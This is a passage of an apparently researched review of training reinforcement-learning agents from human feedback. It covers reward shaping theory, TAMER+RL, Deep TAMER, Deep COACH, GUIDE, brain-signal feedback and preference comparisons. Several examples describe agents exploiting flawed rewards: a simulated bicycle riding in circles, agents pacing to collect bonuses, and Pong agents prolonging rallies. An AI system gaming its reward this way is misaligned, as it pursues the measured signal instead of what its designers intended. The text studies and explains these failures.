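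*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the necessary change to a model can be small. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers in a model with about 7 billion parameters, and its accuracy on school-level maths problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83 per cent. They suggest that the model has to imitate every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not, while a score separates what matters from what doesn't. They also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make them unusually easy to improve.

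Those 13 numbers take up 208 bits, about the same as the number of presses in the noisy version of the maze. But the model produced about 90,000 scored answers during training, more than 400 for every bit in the finished update. So even with an excellent starting point, policy gradients seem to use far more feedback than the size of the change would require.

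## Does adding human feedback to a programmed reward speed learning?

Some tasks have both a trainer and a programmed reward. For example, a sensor can detect whether a robot has reached the door, while a person watches how it gets there. Knox and Stone (2010) argued in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* that the two signals complement each other. The task reward is correct by definition but gives the agent little information, while human feedback gives much more information about each action but is sometimes wrong. An agent trained on both might learn as quickly as TAMER did in Tetris without levelling off so early.

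The simplest way to combine human feedback with a programmed reward is to add them, as Thomaz and colleagues did with Sophie. Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping, and a badly chosen added reward can teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is about getting an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent whose only signal was a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

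To guide the agent to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

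The bonus of 0.1 for each step right in the corridor has the same flaw. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus does no harm, because walking to the goal is worth 1.07 and pacing forever between cells 1 and 2 is worth only 0.53. With a discount factor of 0.99, pacing is worth more than walking to the goal, at 5.03 compared with 1.36.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, identified the bonuses that can't cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

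F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this bonus to the task reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

In the corridor, a natural choice is minus the distance to the goal, so cells 1 to 5 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses are:

| Starting cell | Bonus for a step right | Bonus for a step left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 (bumping into the wall) |
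| 2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

On the direct route, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(2) − Φ(1)] + γ[γΦ(3) − Φ(2)] + γ²[γΦ(4) − Φ(3)] + γ³[γΦ(5) − Φ(4)]

Each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" to γ⁴Φ(5) − Φ(1). Since Φ(5) is 0, the total is 4. An agent that paces between cells 1 and 2 for ever collects (1.3 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.81), which is also 4, and so does one that bumps into the wall for ever. All three behaviours earn the same total bonus, so only the task reward of 1 at the goal makes one better than another.

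The bonus lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that this holds under any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the reward is safe in every task, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know something about that task to be sure.

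The bonuses cancel over a whole run, but they can speed up learning because they arrive early. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for Q-learning with a table, adding the bonus affects behaviour in the same way as starting each Q(s, a) at Φ(s) instead of 0, if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values in the usual ways. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. Every step right would then earn a total of 0, including the task reward, and a step left in cell 2 would immediately earn about −0.15, so the agent would not have to look ahead. A designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent, but an estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tried estimates based on distance to the goal and on completed subgoals, and found that they could reduce learning time substantially.

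### Why a trainer's presses break the rule

Ordinary human feedback does not have this form. A potential depends only on the state, so two actions that take the agent from the same state to the same next state must earn the same bonus. But a trainer may well praise a robot for setting a cup down gently and scold it for dropping the cup into the same position. Feedback also changes over time, as trainers lose interest or raise their standards. Finally, it need not cancel out when the agent goes round a loop of states, which is how the positive circuits in human reward arise.

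Feedback that breaks the rule isn't necessarily harmful. A trainer who gives +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left breaks it when the discount factor is 0.9, but still makes walking to the goal more rewarding than pacing back and forth. However, the theorem doesn't rule out harm if the trainer is lenient or mistaken.

One fix is to turn the feedback into a potential. Knox and Stone tried this in 2010 by setting the potential of each state to the highest approval that a trained TAMER model predicted for any action there. Of the eight methods they tested, this one had the least influence on learning. They suggested that human feedback mostly indicates which action is better in a given state, rather than which states are better. In the corridor, a trainer who praises every step to the right would give cells 1 to 4 the same potential, so all moves between them would earn the same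 bonus and the agent would learn nothing about direction from it. But the trainers had been teaching TAMER agents, which can't use information about the value of states, and may have adapted their feedback to that.

A potential can also change during training. In a 2012 theorem that Bahrpeyma describes, Devlin and Kudenko showed that the best policy is still safe if the bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

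F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The sum telescopes as before, so a designer could revise the potentials after every key press. The potentials must stay within fixed limits, and in a task that ends, the final state's potential must be 0 or another value that doesn't depend on the agent's last action. This fix handles changing standards but still requires feedback about states.

Bahrpeyma also describes *Generalized Reward Matching*, which Forbes and colleagues developed for curiosity bonuses. It allows almost any bonus but subtracts the full amount, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends, so it works only in tasks that end. If the corridor agent received +1 for its first step, the method might subtract 1.37 on its fourth, because a penalty three steps later counts for less.

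The simplest fix is to fade out the human signal. In several of their methods, Knox and Stone multiplied its weight by 0.98 after each episode, so 13 per cent remained after 100 episodes and almost none after 500. The human signal could take any form, since the agent would eventually learn from the task reward alone. But the agent must keep exploring after the signal has faded, or it may never discover that the trainer was wrong.

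### Eight ways to use a trained model

Knox and Stone called their combined approach TAMER+RL. A person first trained a TAMER agent, and its finished approval model, Ĥ, then guided a Sarsa(λ) agent that learned from the task reward. They tested eight ways of doing this on Mountain Car, using two models from their earlier experiment with 19 trainers: one that had performed near the middle of the group and one that had performed best.

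*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested the four most successful methods again on Mountain Car and then on Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for each step that the pole stays up. A method passed all four tests if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER model alone on both total reward over the run and performance at the end.

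| Method | How it uses the model | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the task reward | Passed three tests | No significant effect on Sarsa(λ) |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to Q for choosing actions and for learning | Passed three tests | Passed all four |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only for choosing actions | Passed all four | Passed all four |
| Control sharing | Takes the model's preferred action with probability β, otherwise chooses as usual | Passed all four | Passed all four |

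Here β is the strength of the human influence. Action biasing and control sharing collected significantly more reward than the other two methods in both tasks, and neither was clearly better. In the 2010 experiment, they were also the only methods to collect more total reward than an agent that simply followed the best trainer's model.

The benefit lasted beyond the early episodes. Knox and Stone gave some unaided Sarsa(λ) agents 1,000 episodes of Mountain Car instead of 500. By the end, these agents took about 99 or 103 steps per climb, depending on their starting values. Almost all the combinations that had beaten Sarsa(λ) after 500 episodes still did better. These episode counts leave out the trainer's session with the TAMER agent, which was short compared with a 500-episode run.

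The less successful methods included giving the agent the model's prediction as an extra input, giving it "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action, and training the initial Q values to match the model. Knox and Stone noticed that none of the four worst methods had a fading weight, while three of the four best did. The 2010 experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of fading from the benefit of adding the signal in the right place.

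### Why guiding choices worked better

Reward shaping's poor results may be surprising, because researchers usually suggest it for combining human feedback with a task reward. Knox and Stone explained that reward shaping is meant to guide exploration but does so only indirectly, by distorting the reward. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from experience.

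Suppose an approval model already predicts praise for every step to the right in the corridor, and all Q values are 0. With action biasing, the model determines every choice, so the agent reaches the goal in four steps on its first run. With reward shaping, the agent chooses at random at first, because the model has no effect until the agent has tried an action and received the bonus. Q augmentation guides choices but also interferes with learning, and its results fell between those of the other two methods.

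Guiding choices also avoids the problem that Ng and colleagues' theorem addresses, since the reward doesn't change. Advise has the same advantage.

The case for control sharing is weaker than for action biasing. In Griffith and colleagues' tests with simulated feedback, control sharing came last every time. Knox and Stone compared each method at its best value of β, which a designer would not know in advance. But action biasing and control sharing also did best when the researchers varied β.

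The agent's starting values can also cancel the benefit of human feedback. Programmers often start Q values too high so that the agent will try everything. In Mountain Car, where every step earns a reward of −1, values that start at 0 can only fall. If the trainer's model steers the agent towards a good action, that action's value drops while the untried ones stay at 0, so the good action soon has the lowest value. Knox and Stone found that nearly all eight methods worked better when the values started at about −120, even though Sarsa(λ) without human feedback worked better when they started at 0.

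### Letting the trainer step in at any time

In those experiments, the trainer had finished before the Sarsa(λ) agent started. In 2012, Knox and Stone also built a version that learned from both signals at once. The trainer could let the agent practise alone and step in when it needed help.

A fixed fading schedule doesn't suit this arrangement, because the trainer's influence should return when they do. The new version instead kept a record of where in the task the trainer had recently been active. The influence of the approval model was

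β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the entries of f)

Here f describes the agent's current situation, and e records how recently the agent was trained in similar situations. The fraction runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the maximum influence. If the trainer has just been teaching the car at the bottom of the valley, the fraction might be 0.9 there and 0.05 near the top. The fraction decreases whenever the agent practises without training.

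A typical training session took about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for Cart Pole. Both action biasing and control sharing did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, whether training began at the start or after the agent had practiced for 20 to 25 episodes. Even in the weakest result, control sharing with late training in Cart Pole, the agent earned almost twice the reward of Sarsa(λ). But there were only three runs per condition, too few to establish significance, and one of the authors did all the training.

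Agents earned more total reward when human training started early. Knox and Stone also asked whether a trainer who arrives late should discard what the agent has already learned. The results favored keeping it. Over equal numbers of episodes after training began, agents with previous practice did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth.

### When can a hint save exploration?

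Ng and colleagues' theorem shows which bonuses are safe, but not which are useful. For example, a potential of 0 everywhere is safe but has no effect. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed how much a good hint can reduce the experience an agent needs.

Their hint is an estimate, Ṽ(s), of the return available from each state under the best policy, V*(s). The estimate may be too low, but by no more than a factor β:

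V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

This β, which is unrelated to the β in TAMER+RL, measures how poor the estimate is. At β = 1, the estimate is never too low.

Gupta and colleagues start from an algorithm that encourages exploration by giving extra credit to actions it has rarely tried. They reduce this credit where the hinted value is low, and they cap the agent's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

Suppose the corridor has a side passage of 100 cells, and the hint gives each cell a value of 0.1. If β is 2, no cell in the passage can be worth more than 0.2. Once the agent knows that the main route is worth about 0.7, it can ignore the passage without exploring all of it. If β is 10, the limit rises to 1, so the agent has to check the passage.

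The proof divides the agent's total loss into two parts. The loss from states that the hint can rule out grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. The loss from the remaining states grows with the square root of the number of runs, as it would in a smaller task without a hint. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a hint that points to the correct half roughly halves the number of states to explore.

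A hint therefore saves a lot of experience only when it rules out large parts of the task that the agent would otherwise have explored. The theory doesn't show how much a trainer's key presses would save, because it assumes a table of states and a hint about the value of each one. The failure of Knox and Stone's potential method suggests that approval models may contain little information about those values.

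An older analysis by Laud and DeJong, summarised by Bahrpeyma, applies better to live feedback. They measured the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole task. A trainer who judges each move as it happens makes the horizon very short wherever they are watching.

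### What survives in deep reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues say that designers rarely use potential-based bonuses and usually handcraft rewards that may be biased. In a 2026 review, Bahrpeyma explains why even designers who follow the theorem may not get its full protection in current systems.

Many deep reinforcement learning systems store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Suppose a system stored a step from cell 2 to cell 3 when the potentials were −3 and −2, for a bonus of 1.2. Later it doubles all the potentials. If it recalculates the bonus with the new potential for cell 3 but the old one for cell 2, the bonus becomes 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6, which penalizes a step in the right direction. During live learning, the next step's bonus would compensate for this, but when stored steps mix old and new potentials, the potentials no longer cancel.

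Recalculating both potentials gives a bonus of 2.4, consistent with the new potentials. But each revision slightly changes the reward the network has to learn. Although the best policy stays the same, the theorems don't establish whether a network will find it while the values it is learning keep changing.

The designer also has to set the potential of every final state to 0 explicitly. Otherwise, a network that learns the potentials may give different values to a pit and a goal. The bonuses then add up to different totals depending on where the episode ends, and the agent may prefer the wrong ending.

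In theory, adding the same constant to every potential leaves the best policy unchanged. But according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that doing so measurably affected how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning.

Bahrpeyma also distinguishes shaping from *reward replacement*, in which a learned reward model takes the place of the task reward. Training a language model on a model of human preferences is usually reward replacement. There is then no separate task reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve, so if the reward model is wrong, the agent has no correct reward to learn from.

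## Does it work with deep networks, and how much human time does it take?

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent had only 22 weights to learn, because its designers had chosen 22 useful measurements of the board. A *deep network* can learn from raw input, such as the pixels on a game screen. It passes the input through several layers of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers that control them, called *parameters*. The designer no longer has to choose the measurements, but the shortage of human signals gets worse. Suppose an agent's input is two greyscale images of 160 by 160 pixels, which contain 51,200 numbers. With four actions and a separate weight for every pixel and action, it would have 204,800 weights to learn, while a trainer gives perhaps 1,000 signals in 15 minutes.

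Deep networks that learn from a programmed reward make up for weak signals with practice, often tens of millions of frames of an Atari video game. A person would need about 139 hours to watch ten million frames at 20 frames a second. A method for live trainers therefore has to get more out of each signal or reduce how much the network has to learn from the trainer.

### Deep TAMER: fifteen minutes of bowling

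*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep network to predict the trainer's approval. As in TAMER, the agent took the action with the highest predicted approval. The task was Atari Bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins.

Before collecting any human feedback, the researchers trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to redraw the image from them. They trained it on screens from random play, and it learned to reduce the 51,200 inputs to 100 numbers. They then froze the compressing half, which had 76,035 parameters, so the trainer's feedback only had to train a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and about 2,000 parameters. However, an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it redraw the image, which may not be what the trainer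 cares about.

The second device was to apply each signal to many steps. For a signal h and a recent step with state s and action a, the network reduced the loss

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here w is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. Warnell and colleagues assumed that trainers respond 0.2 to 4 seconds after a step, so at 20 steps a second, one press labelled 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. This gives the network more examples, but many are mislabelled if the trainer meant only the moment of release.

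Finally, the program stored every signal with the steps it might refer to, and kept training on random samples from this *replay buffer*. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, and the program made an extra update from the buffer every 10 steps. In 100 steps, the network learned from about four new signals and ten batches of old ones. The buffer never discarded anything, so when trainers raised their standards, the network also kept learning from praise they had given under the old ones.

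Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes. By the end, six agents had beaten their trainers and the other three had matched them. Warnell and colleagues also compared the agents with two deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, which learned nothing useful from the game's score in the same 15 minutes. Such methods did badly at this game even after 50 to 100 million steps.

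Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents failed too. Warnell and colleagues attributed this to its weighted sum, which is plausible. But Deep TAMER differed from the original in several ways, and they did not test removing the autoencoder and the replay buffer separately, so their results don't show how much each helped. Bowling also suits live feedback unusually well, since a good throw needs only a few well-timed actions and the trainer can see the result within seconds.

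### Deep COACH: fewer than a hundred signals

Dilip Arumugam and colleagues made similar changes to COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agent saw colour images from a room in the game Minecraft and could walk forward or turn left or right. An autoencoder trained on 10,000 images from random behaviour again supplied 100 features, and the trainer's signals changed only the small network that used them.

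The original COACH has a trace that runs on continuously. Deep COACH cuts experience into windows, each of which ends with a signal F and contains at most the ten steps before it. To learn from a stored window, the program works through its steps and builds up a trace:

e ← λe + k ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The factor k is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. It corrects for changes in the policy since then. If the probability was 0.3 and is now 0.6, k is 2. The program then averages F × e over 16 windows and changes the policy in that direction. With λ at 0.35, the step before the last gets about a third as much credit as the last one, so a signal mostly affects two or three steps.

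The update also includes the entropy regularisation described earlier, a strong bonus for keeping the policy random. Its main purpose here was to let trainers see that their feedback worked. The agent always took its most probable action, because random switching would have made it hard to judge. Suppose each press shifts the difference between two preferences by 0.05. If the favoured action has a probability of 0.55, five presses make the agent switch. If it has a probability of 0.99, switching takes 92 presses, and a trainer who sees no effect may well give up long before that. Always taking the most probable action breaks an assumption behind the correction k, but Arumugam and colleagues accepted this for the sake of usability.

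Two of the paper's authors did all the training, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. They taught the agent to walk to a gold block and, separately, to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each behavior took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals to teach. Early in the block task, most signals were punishments. Trainers usually favor praise, but these two knew the algorithm.

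A version of COACH without the deep policy network occasionally got stuck on a single action that feedback could not change. Deep TAMER learned to find the block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On the patrol task it kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses, but it usually corrected them within a few updates. These results are a demonstration by experts, as Arumugam and colleagues presented them, with five trials per method on one task and three on the other.

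### GUIDE: feedback without key presses

By 2024, evidence was still lacking from people who hadn't designed the algorithm. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the method and paid them $20 each. Instead of pressing keys, trainers moved a mouse up and down a scale while they watched, so the program always had a current score between −1 and +1. It applied each score to what the agent had been doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the other tasks. The researchers chose these delays by trying the interface themselves.

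The agent learned from the sum

r = trainer's score + task reward

with a discount factor of 0.99. Bahrpeyma classes Deep TAMER as reward replacement, because its agent never receives a task reward. GUIDE instead adds the human signal to one, as in reward shaping, which did poorly in Knox and Stone's experiments and can reward an agent for going in circles.

The design of GUIDE's tasks probably prevented the agent from looping to collect praise. In Find Treasure, the agent searched a maze it could see only in part, and in Hide-and-Seek it chased a moving opponent. Both tasks gave +10 for success and −1 for every step, and Find Treasure attempts ended after 15 seconds. If the program added the trainer's score without rescaling it, even constant full approval only cancelled the −1 for each step, so no loop could earn a net positive reward. The third task was a version of Bowling with ten rolls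 per game, and the agent could not gain extra rolls by delaying. GUIDE's success therefore doesn't show that accumulating live praise is safe in general.

Each trainer gave feedback for 10 minutes. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the trainer's scores from what the agent saw and did. After the trainer left, this network supplied the scores for another 10 minutes of training.

In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of DDPG, the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone, and GUIDE reached DDPG's final level in half the time. The gain in Bowling was slight. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER adapted for continuous actions. That version used separate good and bad signals and had no task reward to learn from, so the gap does not measure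 the benefit of the mouse alone.

Part of GUIDE's advantage seems to come from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, the guided agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than the unguided ones, but by the end of training both groups explored at about the same rate.

### Some people are better trainers

Before training, the participants took six short tests, including reaction time, mental rotation and predicting where a moving ball would go. The 15 highest scorers trained agents that did better than average. Mental rotation and a related test of fitting shapes together best predicted agent performance overall, while reaction time mattered in Hide-and-Seek, where the situation changes quickly. Zhang and colleagues report a significant correlation between test ranking and agent performance. However, the published coefficient is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the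 strength of the relationship is unclear.

Zhang and colleagues used a fixed delay rather than fitting it to each person, which may explain some of the differences. If a trainer takes two seconds to react and the program is set for one, it applies every score to the wrong second of behaviour.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

The network that took over from the trainer had to learn from scores whose meaning might change during the session. Suppose a trainer gives 0.2 for standing still and 0.6 for exploring in the first minute, then −0.3 and 0.1 in the eighth. The trainer preferred exploring by 0.4 both times, but a network that predicts scores will settle on averages of about −0.05 and 0.35 and treat the difference between the two minutes as noise.

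Ji and Chen used this idea in Pref-GUIDE. They recruited nobody new and reused the recordings from GUIDE's 50 trainers, with five minutes of feedback from each person in Bowling and ten in each of the other tasks. The program takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and compares every possible pair, which makes 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it counts them as a tie. A network then learns a reward r for each short piece of behaviour, so that the probability of preferring piece A to piece B is

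e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The 45 comparisons contain no more information than the ten scores they came from. They leave out how a score relates to one given several minutes earlier, which Ji and Chen thought was the least reliable part. This also leaves out genuine judgments that one whole attempt was better than another.

Agents then trained on the learned reward without people, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze tasks. The comparison method beat GUIDE in all three tasks when it used feedback from the 15 trainers who scored highest on the tests, but it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure when it used feedback from all 50 trainers. Removing either the short window or the ties made the results worse.

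Ji and Chen used voting to deal with unreliable trainers. They used each person's network to compare pairs of behaviours from everyone's recordings, then trained a new network on the share of votes each behaviour received. This version did best in every task, whichever group of trainers supplied the starting agents. In both maze tasks it also beat a detailed reward programmed by experts, which Zhang and colleagues had regarded as an upper limit. Pooling all the scores to train one network worked better in the simple Bowling task than in the mazes, where voting was clearly superior.

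However, an agent trained on the vote needs more than eight hours of human time, ten minutes from each of 50 people. That may be worthwhile if many agents can share the same reward, but it would be a lot of time for someone who wants to teach one robot a personal habit.

### Choosing when to ask

An agent could also save human time by asking for help only when it needs it. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested a rule under which the agent asks when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. The agent must wait after each request before asking again, and it can make only a fixed number of requests.

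The "human" in this experiment was a program, and when asked it supplied the correct action, which is more informative than praise. A simulated robot arm had to grasp a cube, with a task reward that already included a bonus for getting closer:

| When the agent asked | Final success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% |
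| Always | 100% | 26.6% |

The rule halved the number of requests compared with constant asking, but so did asking at random. The experiment therefore supports asking less often, at least in an easy task, but gives no evidence that stalled progress is the right moment to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H acknowledge that the task was too simple to distinguish the rule from random asking. They expect the rule to do better in harder tasks, and it did spread its requests more evenly. It is unclear how well people would answer such requests. In Coroiu and colleagues' workshop, scheduled prompts produced more ratings but less informative ones.

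### Reading approval from the brain

Several groups have tried to do without deliberate feedback. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain activity from 25 people with a headband that measures blood flow by shining infrared light through the forehead. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a bird in a simple game, for two to five minutes at a time. The researchers then used a program to predict from the recordings whether the agent was performing well.

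This study tested only the decoding and did not train an agent with it. The program's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for telling good behaviour from bad was 0.67 on people whose data it had trained on. On new people it ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, and guessing would score 0.50. Further training on a fifth of a new person's data raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.57. The signal also lags five to seven seconds behind events, a much longer delay than with a key press.

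In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 of these people to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster when the decoded signal adjusted its Q values, and slightly faster when the signal determined which stored experience to replay. Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. This agrees with Knox and Stone's finding that human feedback helps more when it influences choices than when it changes the reward. The benefit disappeared if the recordings were added after the early stage of training.

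Both studies involve a circularity, because the decoder learned from labels produced by programs that could already do the task almost perfectly. The labels therefore reflected how good an action was, regardless of what the person watching thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For a new task that no agent has mastered, a designer would have no such labels.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a robot arm using electrical signals that the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. The reward at each step was 1 minus the probability of a mistake decoded from these signals, combined with a sparse reward for success and penalty for collisions. After 150,000 steps, the arm moved an object past obstacles in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent with a detailed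 programmed reward and none with the sparse reward and penalty alone. Results varied greatly between runs.

The 12 people who produced these signals never saw the arm. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from an earlier experiment in which they had watched a different robot. Each recording lasted two seconds, so one person would need 83 hours to produce 150,000 non-overlapping recordings. Overlapping them would reduce that time, but the person would still have to watch attentively, even though the signal takes no effort to produce.

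### Human time compared

The table includes GUIDE's signals at the rate in Ji and Chen's data, two scores per second.

| Study | People | Human time per agent | Signals | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues | 9 | 15 minutes, plus 10 of practice | About 1,000 | Atari Bowling | Agents matched or beat their trainers |
| Arumugam and colleagues | 2 authors | 10–15 minutes | Under 100 | Finding a block; patrolling a room | Learned both, with lapses |
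| Zhang and colleagues | 50 | 10 minutes | About 1,200 in a maze task | Bowling and two maze tasks | Up to 30 points above task reward alone; little gain in Bowling |
| Ji and Chen, voting | The same 50 | 250 minutes in Bowling, 500 in each maze task, shared by all agents | About 30,000 or 60,000 | The same three | Best in all three |
| Muraleedharan and Anamika J H | None; a program answered | None | 0.66 requests per success | Grasping a cube | 100% success, as with random asking |
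| Kim and colleagues | 12, recorded earlier | No live time | Replayed brain signals | Moving an object past obstacles | 39% success |
| Santaniello and colleagues | 21, recorded earlier | No live time | Replayed brain signals | Picking up and placing a cube | Faster learning with two of three methods |

These experiments don't show whether larger networks need more human time. The sessions of 10 or 15 minutes were about as long as people spent teaching TAMER to play Tetris, but the experimenters fixed their length, and none of them compared deep networks of several sizes. In Deep TAMER and Deep COACH, the trainer's signals changed only a few thousand parameters at most, so these experiments show that a person can quickly train a small network on top of a large frozen one. GUIDE is better evidence that people can help train a whole image network, since its description includes no separate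 pretraining, but its agents also had a task reward.

Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to robots. They concluded that human feedback alone was not enough for good performance, and that developers generally had to train the robot in simulation first, sometimes with simulated feedback. At least ten studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit the kinds of people who would eventually work with the robots.

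Other researchers ask people to rate recordings instead of keeping up with an agent as it learns. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated recorded clips of up to 200 steps in a session of about an hour, including practice and questionnaires. Agents then trained five times on a reward learned from those ratings, without anyone having to watch.

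## Why did comparisons overtake live praise, and where is praise still used to train AI?

A person who judges recordings doesn't have to keep pace with the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that in earlier systems such as COACH, the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. No trainer could keep that up for all of an Atari agent's practice, so the researchers asked people to compare pairs of short clips and used a reward model to score everything else.

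### Two clips and a choice

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent practises with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which maximises the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, apart from the pairs that people couldn't compare.

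The reward model gives every step a number. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the model's probability that a person prefers A has the form that Pref-GUIDE later used:

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a step right in the corridor and −0.5 for a step left. A clip of two steps right totals 1 and a clip of one step each way totals 0, so the model gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will prefer the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the figure to about 0.71. This assumption stops one mistake on an obvious pair from distorting the model.

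The raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per answer and gave 700 answers for a simulated robot task or 5,500 for an Atari game. This took them between 30 minutes and five hours, and their answers covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. At the US minimum wage, five hours of rating cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

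With 700 human answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the programmed reward. The Atari results were less consistent. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score, because raters favoured any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each of these results comes from a single run with human raters. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no one had a reward function. This took 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour.

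### What comparisons fix and what they leave

Comparisons remove several obstacles that slow live training. Raters watch both clips before they answer, so the designer doesn't have to guess how long people take to react. Silence is no longer ambiguous, because raters give an explicit answer about each pair. Rising standards also matter less, as in Pref-GUIDE, because a stricter rater is stricter about both clips. But a rater whose idea of the task changes will still give contradictory answers.

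But a choice between two clips still provides only about one bit of information, and the reward model must also infer which of the many steps in a clip made it better. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Although the human has less work to do, the agent needs as much practice as before.

The reward model is also unreliable on behaviour that no one has compared. When the researchers collected all the simulated comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. Raters therefore have to keep comparing behaviour as the agent changes, although less and less often.

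Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't rule out a positive circuit, a weakness that live praise doesn't have. Adding 1 to the predicted reward for every step in the corridor raises both clips' totals equally, so the model fits the answers just as well, but the agent may behave quite differently. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, walking to the goal has a discounted return of about 2, and pacing forever has one of about 0.25. With rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the returns are about 6 for walking to the goal and 100 for pacing.

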